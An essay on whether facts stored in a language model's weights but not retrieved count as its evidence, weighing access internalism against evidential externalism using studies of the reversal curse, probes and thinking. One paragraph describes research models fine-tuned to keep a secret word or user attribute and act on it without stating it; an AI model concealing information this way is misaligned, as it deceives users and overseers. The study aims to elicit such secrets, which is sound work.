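# Access internalism and evidential externalism applied to trained neural networks

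## What does it mean to have evidence, and why do neural networks make this hard to say?

Access internalism and evidential externalism are rival philosophical views about what it takes for an agent to have evidence. Access internalists hold that only what an agent can become aware of by reflection can justify its beliefs or count as its evidence. Evidential externalists hold that an agent can have evidence without being able to tell by reflection that it has it. Philosophers developed both views for humans, and argued over cases of memory, perception and deception. Language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, make the question harder because a model can encode a fact and still fail to produce it when asked.

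### Evidence and its possession

Evidence is what bears on whether to believe something. Fingerprints at a crime scene and a witness's report, two examples from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism*, both bear on whether the suspect was there. Outside philosophy, the word often refers to physical objects that an officer can seal in a plastic bag. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) contrasts that usage with philosophers' candidates for what evidence is, including sense data, known propositions and a person's current mental states. These candidates differ a great deal, but on each account evidence affects what it is reasonable for someone to believe.

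A fingerprint can be on a window frame for years as evidence that nobody possesses. A detective possesses evidence against the suspect only when she reads the laboratory's report, and her colleague in the next office may still have none. Possession is therefore relative to an agent and a time. Whether a belief is justified also depends on the agent's total evidence. A stranger's word is normally good evidence that his name is Fritz, but it is much weaker evidence for a listener who has learned that he is a pathological liar. If the listener learned this years ago and cannot now recall it, we have to decide whether it is still part of the listener's total evidence.

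Epistemologists use "justification" for the standing that such evidence can give a belief. A justified belief can be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* notes that physicists of the late 1700s plausibly had justification for believing Newton's theory, though Einstein later showed it to be wrong. Propositional justification means having good grounds for a belief, whether or not one holds it. Doxastic justification also requires holding the belief because of those grounds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology* gives the example of the American football coach Mike Ditka, who has excellent reasons to think the Bears will win the Super Bowl but believes it out of wishful thinking. He has propositional but not doxastic justification. Internalists state their view in terms of propositional justification because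 reflection often can't reveal what causes a belief. Propositional justification also suits language models, since one can ask what a model has good grounds to believe without first settling whether it believes it.

Different accounts of what it is to have evidence can imply opposite conclusions about the same case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on evidentialism describes a man who justifiably thinks that most television newscasters are reliable. Fifteen years ago he heard from a good source that one newscaster, Mick Stuppagin, nearly always gets things wrong. That belief is still in his long-term memory, but he cannot recall it, and when a friend asks about Mick he concludes that Mick is reliable. If everything in memory counts as evidence, his conclusion is unjustified, even if he is blameless. If only what he can easily access by reflecting counts, it is justified. A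 third option is to count only what he is thinking about at that moment, but then it is hard to explain how anyone is justified in believing the many things they are not currently thinking about.

### The positions

Access internalism is the view that only what an agent can become aware of by reflection can justify its beliefs or count as its evidence. *Internalism Defended* (Feldman and Conee, 2001) calls this view accessibilism and describes the access as "some special sort". Other writers have specified this as introspection, reflection or direct awareness. Defenders of the view disagree about how much time the agent gets to reflect, and about whether it must also be able to work out that its grounds are good enough. On the usual version, the testimony about Mick is not part of the man's evidence while he cannot become aware of it by reflection.

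Mentalism is the view that justification depends only on the agent's mental states, whether or not the agent can reach them by reflection. On this view, which Feldman and Conee prefer, two individuals who are exactly alike mentally have justification for the same beliefs, to the same extent. In one of their examples, an expert and a novice get the same good look at a woodpecker, but only the expert has justification for believing that it is one, because only she has reasonable beliefs about what woodpeckers look like. A mentalist may count dispositional states, such as beliefs a person holds while asleep, as well as conscious ones. *How Seemings Resolve Bergmann's Dilemma for Internalism* reports that internalists are increasingly moving from access internalism to mentalism. Mentalism is difficult to apply to a neural network because we must first decide whether a pattern in the network's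 parameters is a mental state of any kind.

Evidential externalism is the view that an agent can have evidence without being able to tell by reflection that it does. Its best-known form is Timothy Williamson's thesis E=K, which says that an agent's total evidence is exactly what the agent knows. Fratantonio (2019), in *Evidential Internalism and Evidential Externalism*, explains it with a pair of twins, Gary and Barry, who both have an experience as of two bananas in a bowl. Gary is looking at bananas, while Barry is a brain in a vat. Only Gary knows that there are two bananas in the bowl, so on E=K only Gary has that fact as evidence, although someone in Barry's position could not detect the difference. Another form of externalism identifies evidence with whatever the agent has stored, including what it cannot recall. On this view, a false belief in long-term memory counts as evidence, but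 on E=K it does not, because nobody can know a falsehood.

Many epistemologists define evidential externalism differently. Fratantonio, following a common usage, defines it as the denial that an agent's evidence depends only on its non-factive mental states, roughly those it could be in whatever its surroundings were like. E=K is also externalist by this definition. The view that all stored beliefs are evidence need not be externalist in this sense, since Gary and Barry could have the same beliefs in memory, and a mentalist could accept it. Classifying views by access makes it externalist, and access is what is in doubt when a model fails to produce a fact that it encodes. Some externalists also reject E=K. *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* defends a more liberal theory, on which publicly known facts are paradigm cases of evidence but an agent's evidence can go beyond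 what it knows.

This list omits reliabilism, a well-known form of externalism, because it is a theory of justified belief and in its simplest form need not mention evidence. Process reliabilism, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, holds that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it. The Stanford entry on evidence gives the example of a reliable clairvoyant whose total evidence suggests that she has no such power. Simple reliabilism still counts her clairvoyant beliefs as justified. Similarly, a reliabilist could approve of a model's answers about geography because the process behind them is usually right, and leave open what evidence the model had. Reliabilists can add a theory of evidence, and *Reliabilism and Its Rivals* (2026) surveys hybrids with evidentialism. Like everyone else, they must then decide what counts as evidence. Goldman and Beddor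 (2015), in *Notes to Reliabilist Epistemology*, mention several candidates for which inputs to a belief-forming process should count, from justified beliefs in general to knowledge alone.

### Where a fact can be in a language model

A model can correctly say that the British rock band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) uses this example to illustrate a common failure called the reversal curse. A person who knew the answer to the first question would normally be able to answer the second, or at least recognise that she had the information she needed. When the model is asked the second question, is the fact about Oasis part of its evidence?

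A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model, so the same weights serve every conversation. Saying that the fact about Oasis is in the weights means that they dispose the model to produce it under suitable conditions, since no weight is itself a sentence about Oasis. Much then depends on which conditions count as suitable. Calderon and colleagues choose generous ones, counting a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context resembling the text from which it probably learned it. A fact encoded in this sense is a stored fact, whether or not the model can produce it when asked.

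Activations are the numbers the network computes from its weights and the text it is given, so they change with every question. A fact could be in the activations in the sense that researchers can read it off with a probe, a small classifier trained on them, or in the sense that the network uses it to compute the answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that information researchers can decode from a representation need not be information the model uses. For example, a probe might find traces of Oasis in the activations of a model that goes on to name the wrong band.

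The matter looks simpler for the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at once: the user's question, any documents that come with it, and what the model has already written in the conversation. If the user pastes in a history of Oasis that mentions the Boardwalk, that fact is in the context window, whatever the weights encode. The fact is then available to the model, but the model can still produce an answer that ignores it, just as a person can have a page open on their desk and overlook the line that matters.

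A fact is in the output, the text the model returns, when the model states it. This is the most visible of these conditions, but it is a poor test of whether the model possesses the fact. A model can name Oasis by a lucky guess, and it can possess the name but leave it out of an answer because nobody asked for it.

Thinking is text that a model generates for itself before it answers, which gives it more computation per question. Calderon and colleagues use the word both for prompts that tell a model to reason step by step and for the dedicated thought tokens of models optimised for thinking. Suppose the model is asked about the Boardwalk and lists well-known bands and the place where each first played. When it reaches Oasis, it produces the fact from band to venue, the direction it can manage. The fact is then in its context window, where it can shape the final answer. Retrieval means bringing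 a stored fact into the current computation so that it can shape an answer, and thinking is one way to do this.

It is not obvious how epistemologists' categories apply to these parts. Something "before the mind" might correspond to an activation, to a line in the context window, or to neither. Asking what the model knows does not easily resolve this. By Calderon and colleagues' definition, a model knows a fact only if it answers questions about it correctly across different phrasings and in both directions, so the model in the example encodes the fact about Oasis but does not know it. That definition is designed for measurement, and Gardiner's entry *Evidence* (2021) in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not help to check it against a philosophical one, because the entry lists knowledge as only one candidate for what evidence is. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues,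 2024) compared research on language models with standard epistemological accounts of knowledge and found inconsistencies and gaps in how the researchers conceive of knowledge.

### Two meanings of "accessible on reflection"

Access internalism uses the phrase "accessible on reflection", which can mean two things. It can mean that the fact itself comes to mind when the agent considers the matter. For a language model this is retrieval, as when a user asks about the Boardwalk and "Oasis" enters the computation. It can also mean that the agent has reflective access, the ability to tell, from the inside, that it has a given piece of information or is in a given state. A model would show reflective access by correctly reporting that it has the answer stored, based on its own condition rather than on general statistics about models.

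The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* makes a closely related distinction about the grounds of human knowledge. Suppose someone learns from a friend that geese have landed in the park. She may be able to recall the friend's testimony without being able to recognise it as the basis of her knowledge, much as a person can see an electrical transformer without realising that it is one. A weak internalist requires only awareness of the testimony, while a strong internalist also requires awareness that it is her basis.

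Retrieval and reflective access can each occur without the other. A person with a name on the tip of her tongue can tell that she has it but cannot produce it. A quiz contestant may give a correct answer she learned long ago and sincerely believe she is guessing. If retrieval under some phrasing is enough for access, the model has access to the fact about Oasis, because it produces the fact when a user asks about the band. If access requires retrieving the fact in response to the question at hand, the model lacks access when the user asks about the club. If access means being able to tell that one has the fact, neither result settles whether the model has access, since it might produce "the Boardwalk" without being able to distinguish a stored fact from a plausible invention.

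### Why decisions depend on the answer

Expected-value reasoning ranks options by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and summing the results. These probabilities are relative to the agent's evidence. Bayesians, for instance, hold that reasonable degrees of belief depend on the agent's prior probabilities and evidence. Suppose someone offers the model a ticket that costs $3 and pays $10 if the famous band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk was known for its two brothers. The model can readily produce the fact that Oasis were known for their two brothers. If its evidence also includes the stored fact about their first gig, the probability of winning is close to 1 and the ticket has an expected gain of about $7. If that fact is not part of its evidence, and the remaining evidence makes the probability of winning 0.1, the ticket has an expected loss of $2.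 Maximising expected value therefore favours buying the ticket in the first case but not in the second, so we can't apply the rule without first specifying the model's evidence.

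## What facts do models store without being able to retrieve them?

A model that cannot name Oasis when a user asks about the Boardwalk may not store the fact, may store it but fail to retrieve it for that question, or may retrieve it but withhold it, for example because training has made the model prone to answer "unsure". Withholding here means only that the fact reaches the computation but not the output, which requires no intention. The user sees the same failure in all three cases. A fact that the model doesn't store can't count as its evidence on any of the views above, and a fact that it retrieves but withholds is already available to its computation. The remaining question is whether models store facts that they don't retrieve, and how common such facts are.

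### Facts that surface only in their original context

Calderon and colleagues looked for such facts by varying the prompt. Their benchmark contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions for each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. Two of the ten questions test whether a model encodes this. The model reads the Wikipedia passage up to where Paterson's name would appear, and must either continue the text or answer a question about the missing name. Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two give the band and ask for the bassist, and two give the bassist and ask for the band. In each pair, one question stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other is worded as a user might type it. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

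The researchers put the questions to 13 models, with and without thinking, and collected eight responses to each question. Gemini-2.5-Pro, itself one of the 13, graded the responses, and a second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample. If c responses to a question q are correct and i are incorrect, the question's grade is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

A model encodes a fact if at least one of the two encoding questions (the set E) has a grade above 0.5. It knows the fact if all four recall questions (the set Q) do:

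encodes: ∃q ∈ E, g(q) > 0.5

knows: ∀q ∈ Q, g(q) > 0.5

The test for encoding is deliberately easier to pass than the test for recall, because one success in a helpful context shows that the fact is somewhere in the weights but not that the model can recall it reliably. The researchers always tested encoding with thinking turned off, so that a model could not pass by working out the answer from other facts.

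The table gives the results for five of the models as percentages of the gradable facts, except in the last column. That column gives the percentage of facts that a model recovers by thinking, out of those it encodes but does not know without thinking.

| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without thinking | Encoded and known only with thinking | Encoded but not known even with thinking | Share that thinking recovers |
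|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 64 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 34 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 21 |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 4 |

Gemini-3-Pro encodes nearly all the facts, but 25.8% of all the facts are encoded and not known without thinking. For GPT-5 the figure is 33.7%. Among the models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered between 40% and 65% of such facts. GPT-4.1 and the Gemma models only received a prompt to reason step by step, which helped less. Increasing a model's size seems to improve storage more than retrieval. From the smallest to the largest Gemma model, the share of facts neither encoded nor known falls from 85.2% to 23.1%, while the share encoded but not recalled even with thinking rises from 13.0% to 31.6%.

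The figures for failed recall are easy to overinterpret because they include facts that a model can retrieve in one direction. If a model always names the bassist when given the band but can never name the band when given the bassist, it does not know the fact by this definition, even though it retrieves it for two of the four questions. Of the facts that the larger models did not know without thinking, they failed only the reverse questions for 40–50% and failed in both directions for another 15–30%. They could therefore retrieve most of these facts in at least one direction.

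GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. When the questions offered four options, the reverse ones were about as easy as the direct ones for four of the 13 models and easier for the other nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the reverse connection but fail to retrieve it. But if "Oasis" is among the options, a model could check it by going from the band to the venue, without having stored the reverse connection. Still, the result shows that a stored fact can affect the answer once something in the prompt points to it.

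Retrieval also depends on how prominent a fact is. Gemini-3-Pro encodes 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalls 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group but only 63.3% in the second.

The encoding test may count some facts as stored when they are not, since a hundred-word passage can contain clues to the missing name. The researchers excluded names that the passage made easy to guess, and Gemma3-1B's failure on most of the facts suggests that the passages contain few useful clues. A larger model might still be better than a small one at guessing from them.

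Thinking also may not always work by retrieving the stored fact. A model could instead infer the answer from other facts, or produce more varied answers and hit the right one more often. Greater variety does not explain the results for models trained to think, because thinking made their correct answers more consistent. Thinking also led these models to the right answer for fewer than 20% of the facts they did not encode. Calderon and colleagues concede that inference could produce some of this pattern, since a model that lacks a fact may lack neighbouring facts too. They think retrieval is the simpler explanation for questions that need no chain of reasoning.

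### Right answers that a model never generates

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked inside the network instead. They tested three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) on about 1,700 questions of four kinds: who is married to a given person, which company makes a given product, which label represents a given musician, and who wrote a given book. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, adding the right answer from their dataset if it had not come up. They then scored every answer in several ways and measured how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones.

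Their measure, K, is the fraction of pairs that a score puts in the right order. Let Ω be the set of all pairs (a, ã) in which a is a correct answer to the question q and ã is a plausible incorrect one, and let S be the scoring method. Then

K = (1/|Ω|) × Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, ã)]

where the sum runs over all the pairs in Ω, and the bracket counts 1 if the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. When K = 1, every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. Gekhman and colleagues call K a degree of knowledge, though a philosopher might want more from knowledge than a good ordering.

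External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to words in its output. One is the probability of generating the answer, another adjusts this for the answer's length, and a third is the probability that the model labels the answer correct when given both the question and the answer. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's activations. Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge if the probe's K is statistically significantly higher than that of every external score.

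One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. Volvo Buses makes a bus with that name, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", and four incorrect ones, which made eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Gemma's probability of generating "BMW" was 0.761, compared with 0.012 for "Volvo" and almost zero for "Volvo Buses". Ranking the candidates by these probabilities put three of the eight pairs in the right order, so K, the share of pairs ordered correctly, was 0.375. Asking Gemma to judge each candidate put five in the right order (K = 0.625), and the probe ordered all eight correctly. But the probe's score for "Volvo Buses" was only 0.465 on a scale from 0 to 1. K depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can rank a correct answer above every incorrect one without rating it as more likely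 true than false.

The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average relative gap over the best external score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the model never generated the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate once the researchers added it to the list.

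The researchers did have to add the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", themselves. The probe reads the activations after the model has processed the question together with a candidate answer. It therefore shows that the network responds differently to the right answer than to the wrong ones, but not that the right answer is present in the activations when the model has read only the question. Similarly, people can recognise a name that they could not recall. If the probe is picking up what the model stores, then something in the weights connects the B58 with Volvo Buses, but the question alone isn't enough to retrieve it.

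All three models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most nine billion parameters, so the size of the gap may be quite different in current systems. The difference between Llama and Gemma shows how much it can vary. The later studies discussed here test related claims with other tasks and measures, but they do not repeat the comparison of K on newer models.

### What the probe might supply

Researchers train a probe on answers that they have already labelled as right or wrong, so the probe may learn the task from the labels and owe little to the model. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, train a second probe on a control task, which pairs the same inputs with random labels that the probe can only memorise. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. When selectivity is low,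 high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the model. In their experiments on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than more flexible ones of similar accuracy. The check is imperfect, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one, so the control score depends partly on the model's representations.

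Gekhman and colleagues guarded against memorisation in other ways. They removed training questions that also appeared in the test set, and for marriages they made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or vice versa. Their probe was linear, and it did almost as well after training on 1,000 questions as on 2,000. If the facts had come from the labels, doubling the labels should have helped more. A probe can't learn who makes the B58 from labels about other products, though it could learn that some companies are the right answer more often than others.

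They also trained the probe mostly on questions that the model answered correctly, pairing the model's right answer with a wrong one it had produced for the same question. Otherwise the probe might have learned to tell easy questions from hard ones, since much of what probes detect has to do with the question. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on a different model's activations did about as well as probes on the model's own, partly because two models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of the factual questions. Where the models differed, probes on a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. The small advantage for facts suggests that activations carry some information about the model's own memory. K compares answers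 to the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot raise it.

The wording of the answers is harder to rule out. Someone who knew nothing about buses could rank "Volvo Buses" first because the question contains the word "Volvo". *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that when models generate their answers freely, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. The answers in *Inside-Out* are short names, which leave fewer such features to exploit, and the researchers dropped questions that contained the reference answer. But they compared the probe only with other scores from the same model, which does not show how much an outsider could have guessed from the words.

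The probe might also have learned to favour answers that the model finds likely, since its correct training examples were the model's own first choices. This can't explain the 9%, because in those cases the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal signals mainly reflect the recall of associations rather than truth, so a false answer that rests on a strong association produces signals much like those of a true one. "BMW" is strongly associated with "B58", so association alone would have favoured it, but Gemma's probe gave it only 0.024. This is one example and doesn't settle the matter.

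### Would the right prompt be enough?

Calderon and colleagues suggest that in results like these, apparently hidden knowledge may instead be recall that depends on context, so that a suitable prompt would bring it out. *Inside-Out* does not rule this out. It defines K as an average over all phrasings of a question but uses only one phrasing, to save computation. Drawing 1,000 answers makes the correct one more likely to appear, but every attempt starts from the same prompt. That prompt also told the model to return only the answer, which kept it from thinking first. A fact that never appears this way might appear readily if the model first read, say, a paragraph about Swedish buses.

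Rewording the question would probably not be enough. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing Wikipedia's wording with more natural wording and found no significant difference in any of them. More context or more computation did help in their experiments. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that thinking let models answer simple factual questions whose answers were otherwise effectively unreachable. But a model that made up an intermediate fact while thinking was more likely to give a false final answer. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not do their best thinking for recall by default, and that reinforcement learning can improve it. Different training might therefore let Gemini-3-Pro recall some of the facts it failed to recall even with thinking, without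 adding any new facts.

Neither *Inside-Out* nor the Wikipedia study ran both tests on the same facts. To decide between the two readings, researchers could take the answers that a probe ranks first but the model never generates, and give the model the passages it probably learned them from. If the model completed most of the passages, Calderon and colleagues would be right that it had lacked context. If it did not, either the probe detects stored facts that ordinary prompts can't retrieve, or it responds to something other than stored facts. On both Calderon and colleagues' reading and Gekhman and colleagues', the fact is in the weights but the bare question fails to retrieve it. The readings differ on what would retrieve it, which bears on whether the model possesses the fact at all.

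### Facts that a model retrieves but withholds

Some apparent failures of retrieval occur at the last step, when the model chooses its answer. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the tokens (words or parts of words) that a model ranked highest as it began its answer. On questions from the DBpedia database, LLaMA3-8B's top-ranked token matched the right answer 17.2% of the time, but one of its top five did so 57.9% of the time. The 57.9% is probably too high, because three consecutive letters in common counted as a match, so "ton" would pass for "Washington". Another experiment gives stronger evidence. When the model was about to answer "unsure", they blocked that response and let it continue with its next choice. For LLaMA3-70B, accuracy on the most popular DBpedia facts rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. Smaller models gained less, and on some sets of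 questions the change was negligible. Where blocking "unsure" produced the right answer, the fact was already present in the model's computation, but the model would not have given it.

Villuri and colleagues found an extreme case in a logic task. A model with 0.6 billion parameters had to say whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered "yes" every time, although half of them did not follow. A probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" did nearly as well, at 0.89. This difference varied between valid and invalid conclusions, but "yes" always scored higher. Adjusting a single threshold raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. For a model with eight billion parameters, the probe added only 0.008 to what the output scores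 already showed. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores.

That conclusion only partly applies to *Inside-Out*. A constant bias towards "yes" cannot lower K, because K depends only on the order of the scores. But the external score that asked the model to judge each answer was the best of the three in every setting, and it accounts for the small gap in Llama. So some of what Llama fails to generate is available in its output when someone asks the right kind of question. Villuri and colleagues also tested reasoning about premises in the prompt, where there is no stored fact to retrieve.

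Models can withhold a fact and use it at the same time. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models that researchers fine-tuned to hold a secret. The researchers asked one model to give hints for a word of its choice and checked whether it kept choosing its secret word. They asked another model questions whose correct answers depended on the user's gender, which the questions did not reveal. The fine-tuned models did far better on these tests than the original models, which were at or near chance. A model that bases its hints on a secret word has retrieved that word, even if it never states it.

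Calderon and colleagues' method cannot fully separate withheld facts from unretrieved ones. They excluded answers such as "I don't know" from grading, which removes the most obvious form of withholding, but a model may still give a wrong answer when the right one was almost as probable. *Inside-Out* addresses this with a stricter count, which includes a question only if the probe ranks the right answers above all the wrong ones, no right answer appears in 1,000 samples, and the model gives the reference answer a probability below 1%. On average, 7.2% of the questions met all three conditions. The right answer was not a close runner-up in those cases, so withholding is an unlikely explanation unless training had taught the models to suppress these particular answers. It is hard to see why training would suppress facts such as which company made a bus.

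## What does access internalism require, and what follows for a stored fact?

Access internalists disagree about what an agent must have access to, and about whether the agent must be using that access or only be able to use it. Their view seems to imply that a fact which a model stores but fails to retrieve is not part of its evidence. But on some versions, the fact about Oasis can be part of the model's evidence even when the model fails to name the band.

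### Access to grounds and access to justification

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some access internalists, such as Robert Audi, hold that agents have access to the grounds that support their beliefs. Others, such as Roderick Chisholm, make the stronger claim that agents have access to whether they have adequate justification. Smithies defends a version of the stronger claim in *Access Internalism and the Extended Mind*. A juror who remembers all the testimony has access to her grounds, but if she cannot tell whether it is enough to establish guilt, she may lack the access Chisholm describes.

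William Alston argued that internalists cannot easily require access only to a belief's grounds. If access matters because agents have a duty to regulate their beliefs, then access to grounds is of little use to an agent who cannot tell which beliefs those grounds support. Alston thought few people could meet the stronger requirement, and concluded that the argument for internalism was unsound. Feldman and Conee reply that the problem arises only for internalists who think of justification as fulfilling a duty. On their view, having the right evidence is enough, and the agent needn't know any principle about what justifies what.

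Internalists also disagree about whether an agent must be using its access. Smithies discusses a case of Richard Feldman's in which a friend, Jones, assures a hiker that he can manage the climb to Precarious Peak. In one version, the hiker has information stored in memory that Jones tends to overestimate him. In another, a guidebook in the hiker's pocket says that the route is only for experts. Feldman thinks the hiker's belief fits his current evidence in both versions, because the hiker isn't thinking of the information in either. He faults the hiker for using poor methods and not checking.

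Smithies objects that this leaves people with too little evidence. Someone listening to a lecture still knows that Washington is the capital of the United States. Feldman can say that she would know it if she thought of it. But she would also know that she was thinking about rhubarb if she thought of that, and she does not know it now. Likewise, the fact that a model would have a fact in its computation after thinking does not by itself show that it has that fact as evidence beforehand.

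These two disagreements together give four possible requirements. Whether the fact about Oasis meets the requirement when a user asks which band first played at the Boardwalk depends on which one is used.

| What the model needs | Is the stored fact evidence? | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Current awareness of the fact | No, if the question fails to retrieve it | Whether the fact reaches the computation without reaching the output |
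| The ability to become aware of the fact by reflecting | Yes, if thinking would retrieve it | How much thinking the model gets, and whether thinking counts as reflection |
| Current awareness that it has justification | No, if the question fails to retrieve the fact | Whether the computation represents the answer as well supported |
| The ability to tell by reflecting that it has justification | Only if the model could recognise that it has good grounds | Whether the model has reflective access |

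The second row is closest to what most people mean by access internalism, and it makes the fact's status depend on the individual model. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, recovered more than half of its unrecalled facts by thinking. If thinking counts as reflection, and if it works by retrieval, those facts were available to the model on reflection all along. The others were not. The model could reproduce them when given a passage from Wikipedia, but that is more like being reminded by a friend than like reflecting.

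The last row could exclude even facts that the model retrieves easily, such as where Oasis first played, if the model cannot tell recall from invention. Researchers have tried to measure that ability with introspection experiments.

### Norman and the dinner guest

One reason to require access comes from a story by Laurence BonJour. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but he has no evidence for or against the idea that anyone has such a power, or that he does. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York City. The belief is true and results from his clairvoyance, and he has no other evidence about where the President is. The Stanford Encyclopedia reconstructs BonJour's argument roughly like this:

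1. On externalist views of knowledge, the external conditions that turn a belief into knowledge are also enough to justify it.
2. On these views, Norman's belief is knowledge.
3. So on these views, Norman's belief is justified.
4. But Norman's belief is not justified.
5. So these views are mistaken.

BonJour defended the fourth step by appeal to a duty to reflect critically on one's beliefs. If Norman did so, he would find that, as far as he knew, he had no reliable way of telling where the President was. Srinivasan (2020), in *Radical Externalism*, points out that this requires Norman to have a reason to think his belief has a reliable basis, which is more than many internalists want to demand. They can reach the same verdict by requiring only that he be aware of a ground for his belief. If the belief simply pops into his head, he is not aware of anything that could be its ground.

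Some externalists reject the first step. They point to people who can reliably tell male chicks from female ones without knowing how, and who might have knowledge without justification. Others say that justification requires both internal and external conditions, and that Norman meets only the external ones. Reliabilists have also tried to accommodate BonJour's verdict. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) appeals to higher-order defeat, in which considerations about how a belief arose cancel its justification. Egeland's *Unfamiliar Faculties* defends the internalist argument against three recent objections.

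Srinivasan rejects the fourth step. In her example, Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at the home of a white friend from university. The friend's father is generous and polite, but Nour leaves convinced that he is racist against Arabs. On reflection, she can't identify anything he did that would support this, and if pressed she would say that she "just knows". He is in fact racist, and Nour has subconsciously registered subtle cues in his behaviour. Srinivasan finds it intuitive that Nour's belief is justified. Yet Nour, like Norman, has a reliable sensitivity that she is unaware of, and no ground that introspection could reveal. An internalist who uses Norman against externalism must therefore find a relevant difference between the two cases or explain why we should distrust our intuition about Nour.

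Srinivasan's explanation is that Nour lives under bad ideology, her term for widespread false beliefs that sustain oppression. In such conditions, whether a person is in touch with the truth seems to matter more than how things look from her perspective. Schwarz, in *Srinivasan's "radical externalism"*, tests this with a host who isn't racist but has Asperger's syndrome, which Nour senses because she grew up with a brother who has it. Her belief still seems justified, though ideology has nothing to do with it. Schwarz thinks Norman differs from Nour because he has strong reason to distrust his hunch. Norman presumably knows that he learns about his surroundings through his senses, and this is evidence against clairvoyance whatever BonJour stipulates. When Schwarz imagines Norman's evidence as truly balanced, the belief no longer seems unjustified to him.

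This plausibly explains what is wrong with Norman's belief, but it does not help access internalists much with Nour. Someone can have no reason to distrust a hunch and still have no ground for it. To count Nour as justified, access internalists would have to treat her conviction itself as evidence. Norman's conviction would then be evidence too, although other evidence would outweigh it.

### A model that cannot cite a basis

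A model might answer questions about bands' first gigs correctly 99 times out of 100, without documents or a search tool. When a user asks where Oasis first played, it answers "the Boardwalk". When the user asks how it knows, it can't cite any basis for the answer, because it can't identify the text it learned this from and its context window contains no information about its accuracy.

On Schwarz's diagnosis, this model is more like Nour than Norman. Clairvoyance would be very different from the way Norman learns everything else, whereas a language model ordinarily answers from its weights. However, the training text probably included warnings that language models make things up. If these warnings are part of the model's evidence, it has a reason to distrust its answer, as Norman does. But the warnings are also stored, so we have to decide whether stored information is evidence before we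 can use them to settle whether the model's answer is justified.

We can avoid this circle by putting the information in the context window. Suppose the user's prompt includes a convincing but false report that the model usually gets first gigs wrong. The model's answer then seems unjustified, even though the process behind it is as reliable as before. Srinivasan notes that most externalists would agree, because they also require that the agent not have strong misleading evidence to the contrary. If the prompt instead contains an accurate record of the model's successes, the model has a ground it can cite. Of the three versions, access internalists and their opponents disagree only about the original, which includes neither report, and intuitions about it are weak.

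These intuitions may also be about the model's user rather than the model. A user who has checked a thermometer against others is justified in relying on its reading, but nobody thinks the thermometer is justified. Someone who knows the model's record likewise has good reason to believe its answer, and we could easily mistake our intuition about that person for an intuition that the model itself has good reason. We are less likely to make this mistake with Nour, since the question is plainly what she should believe.

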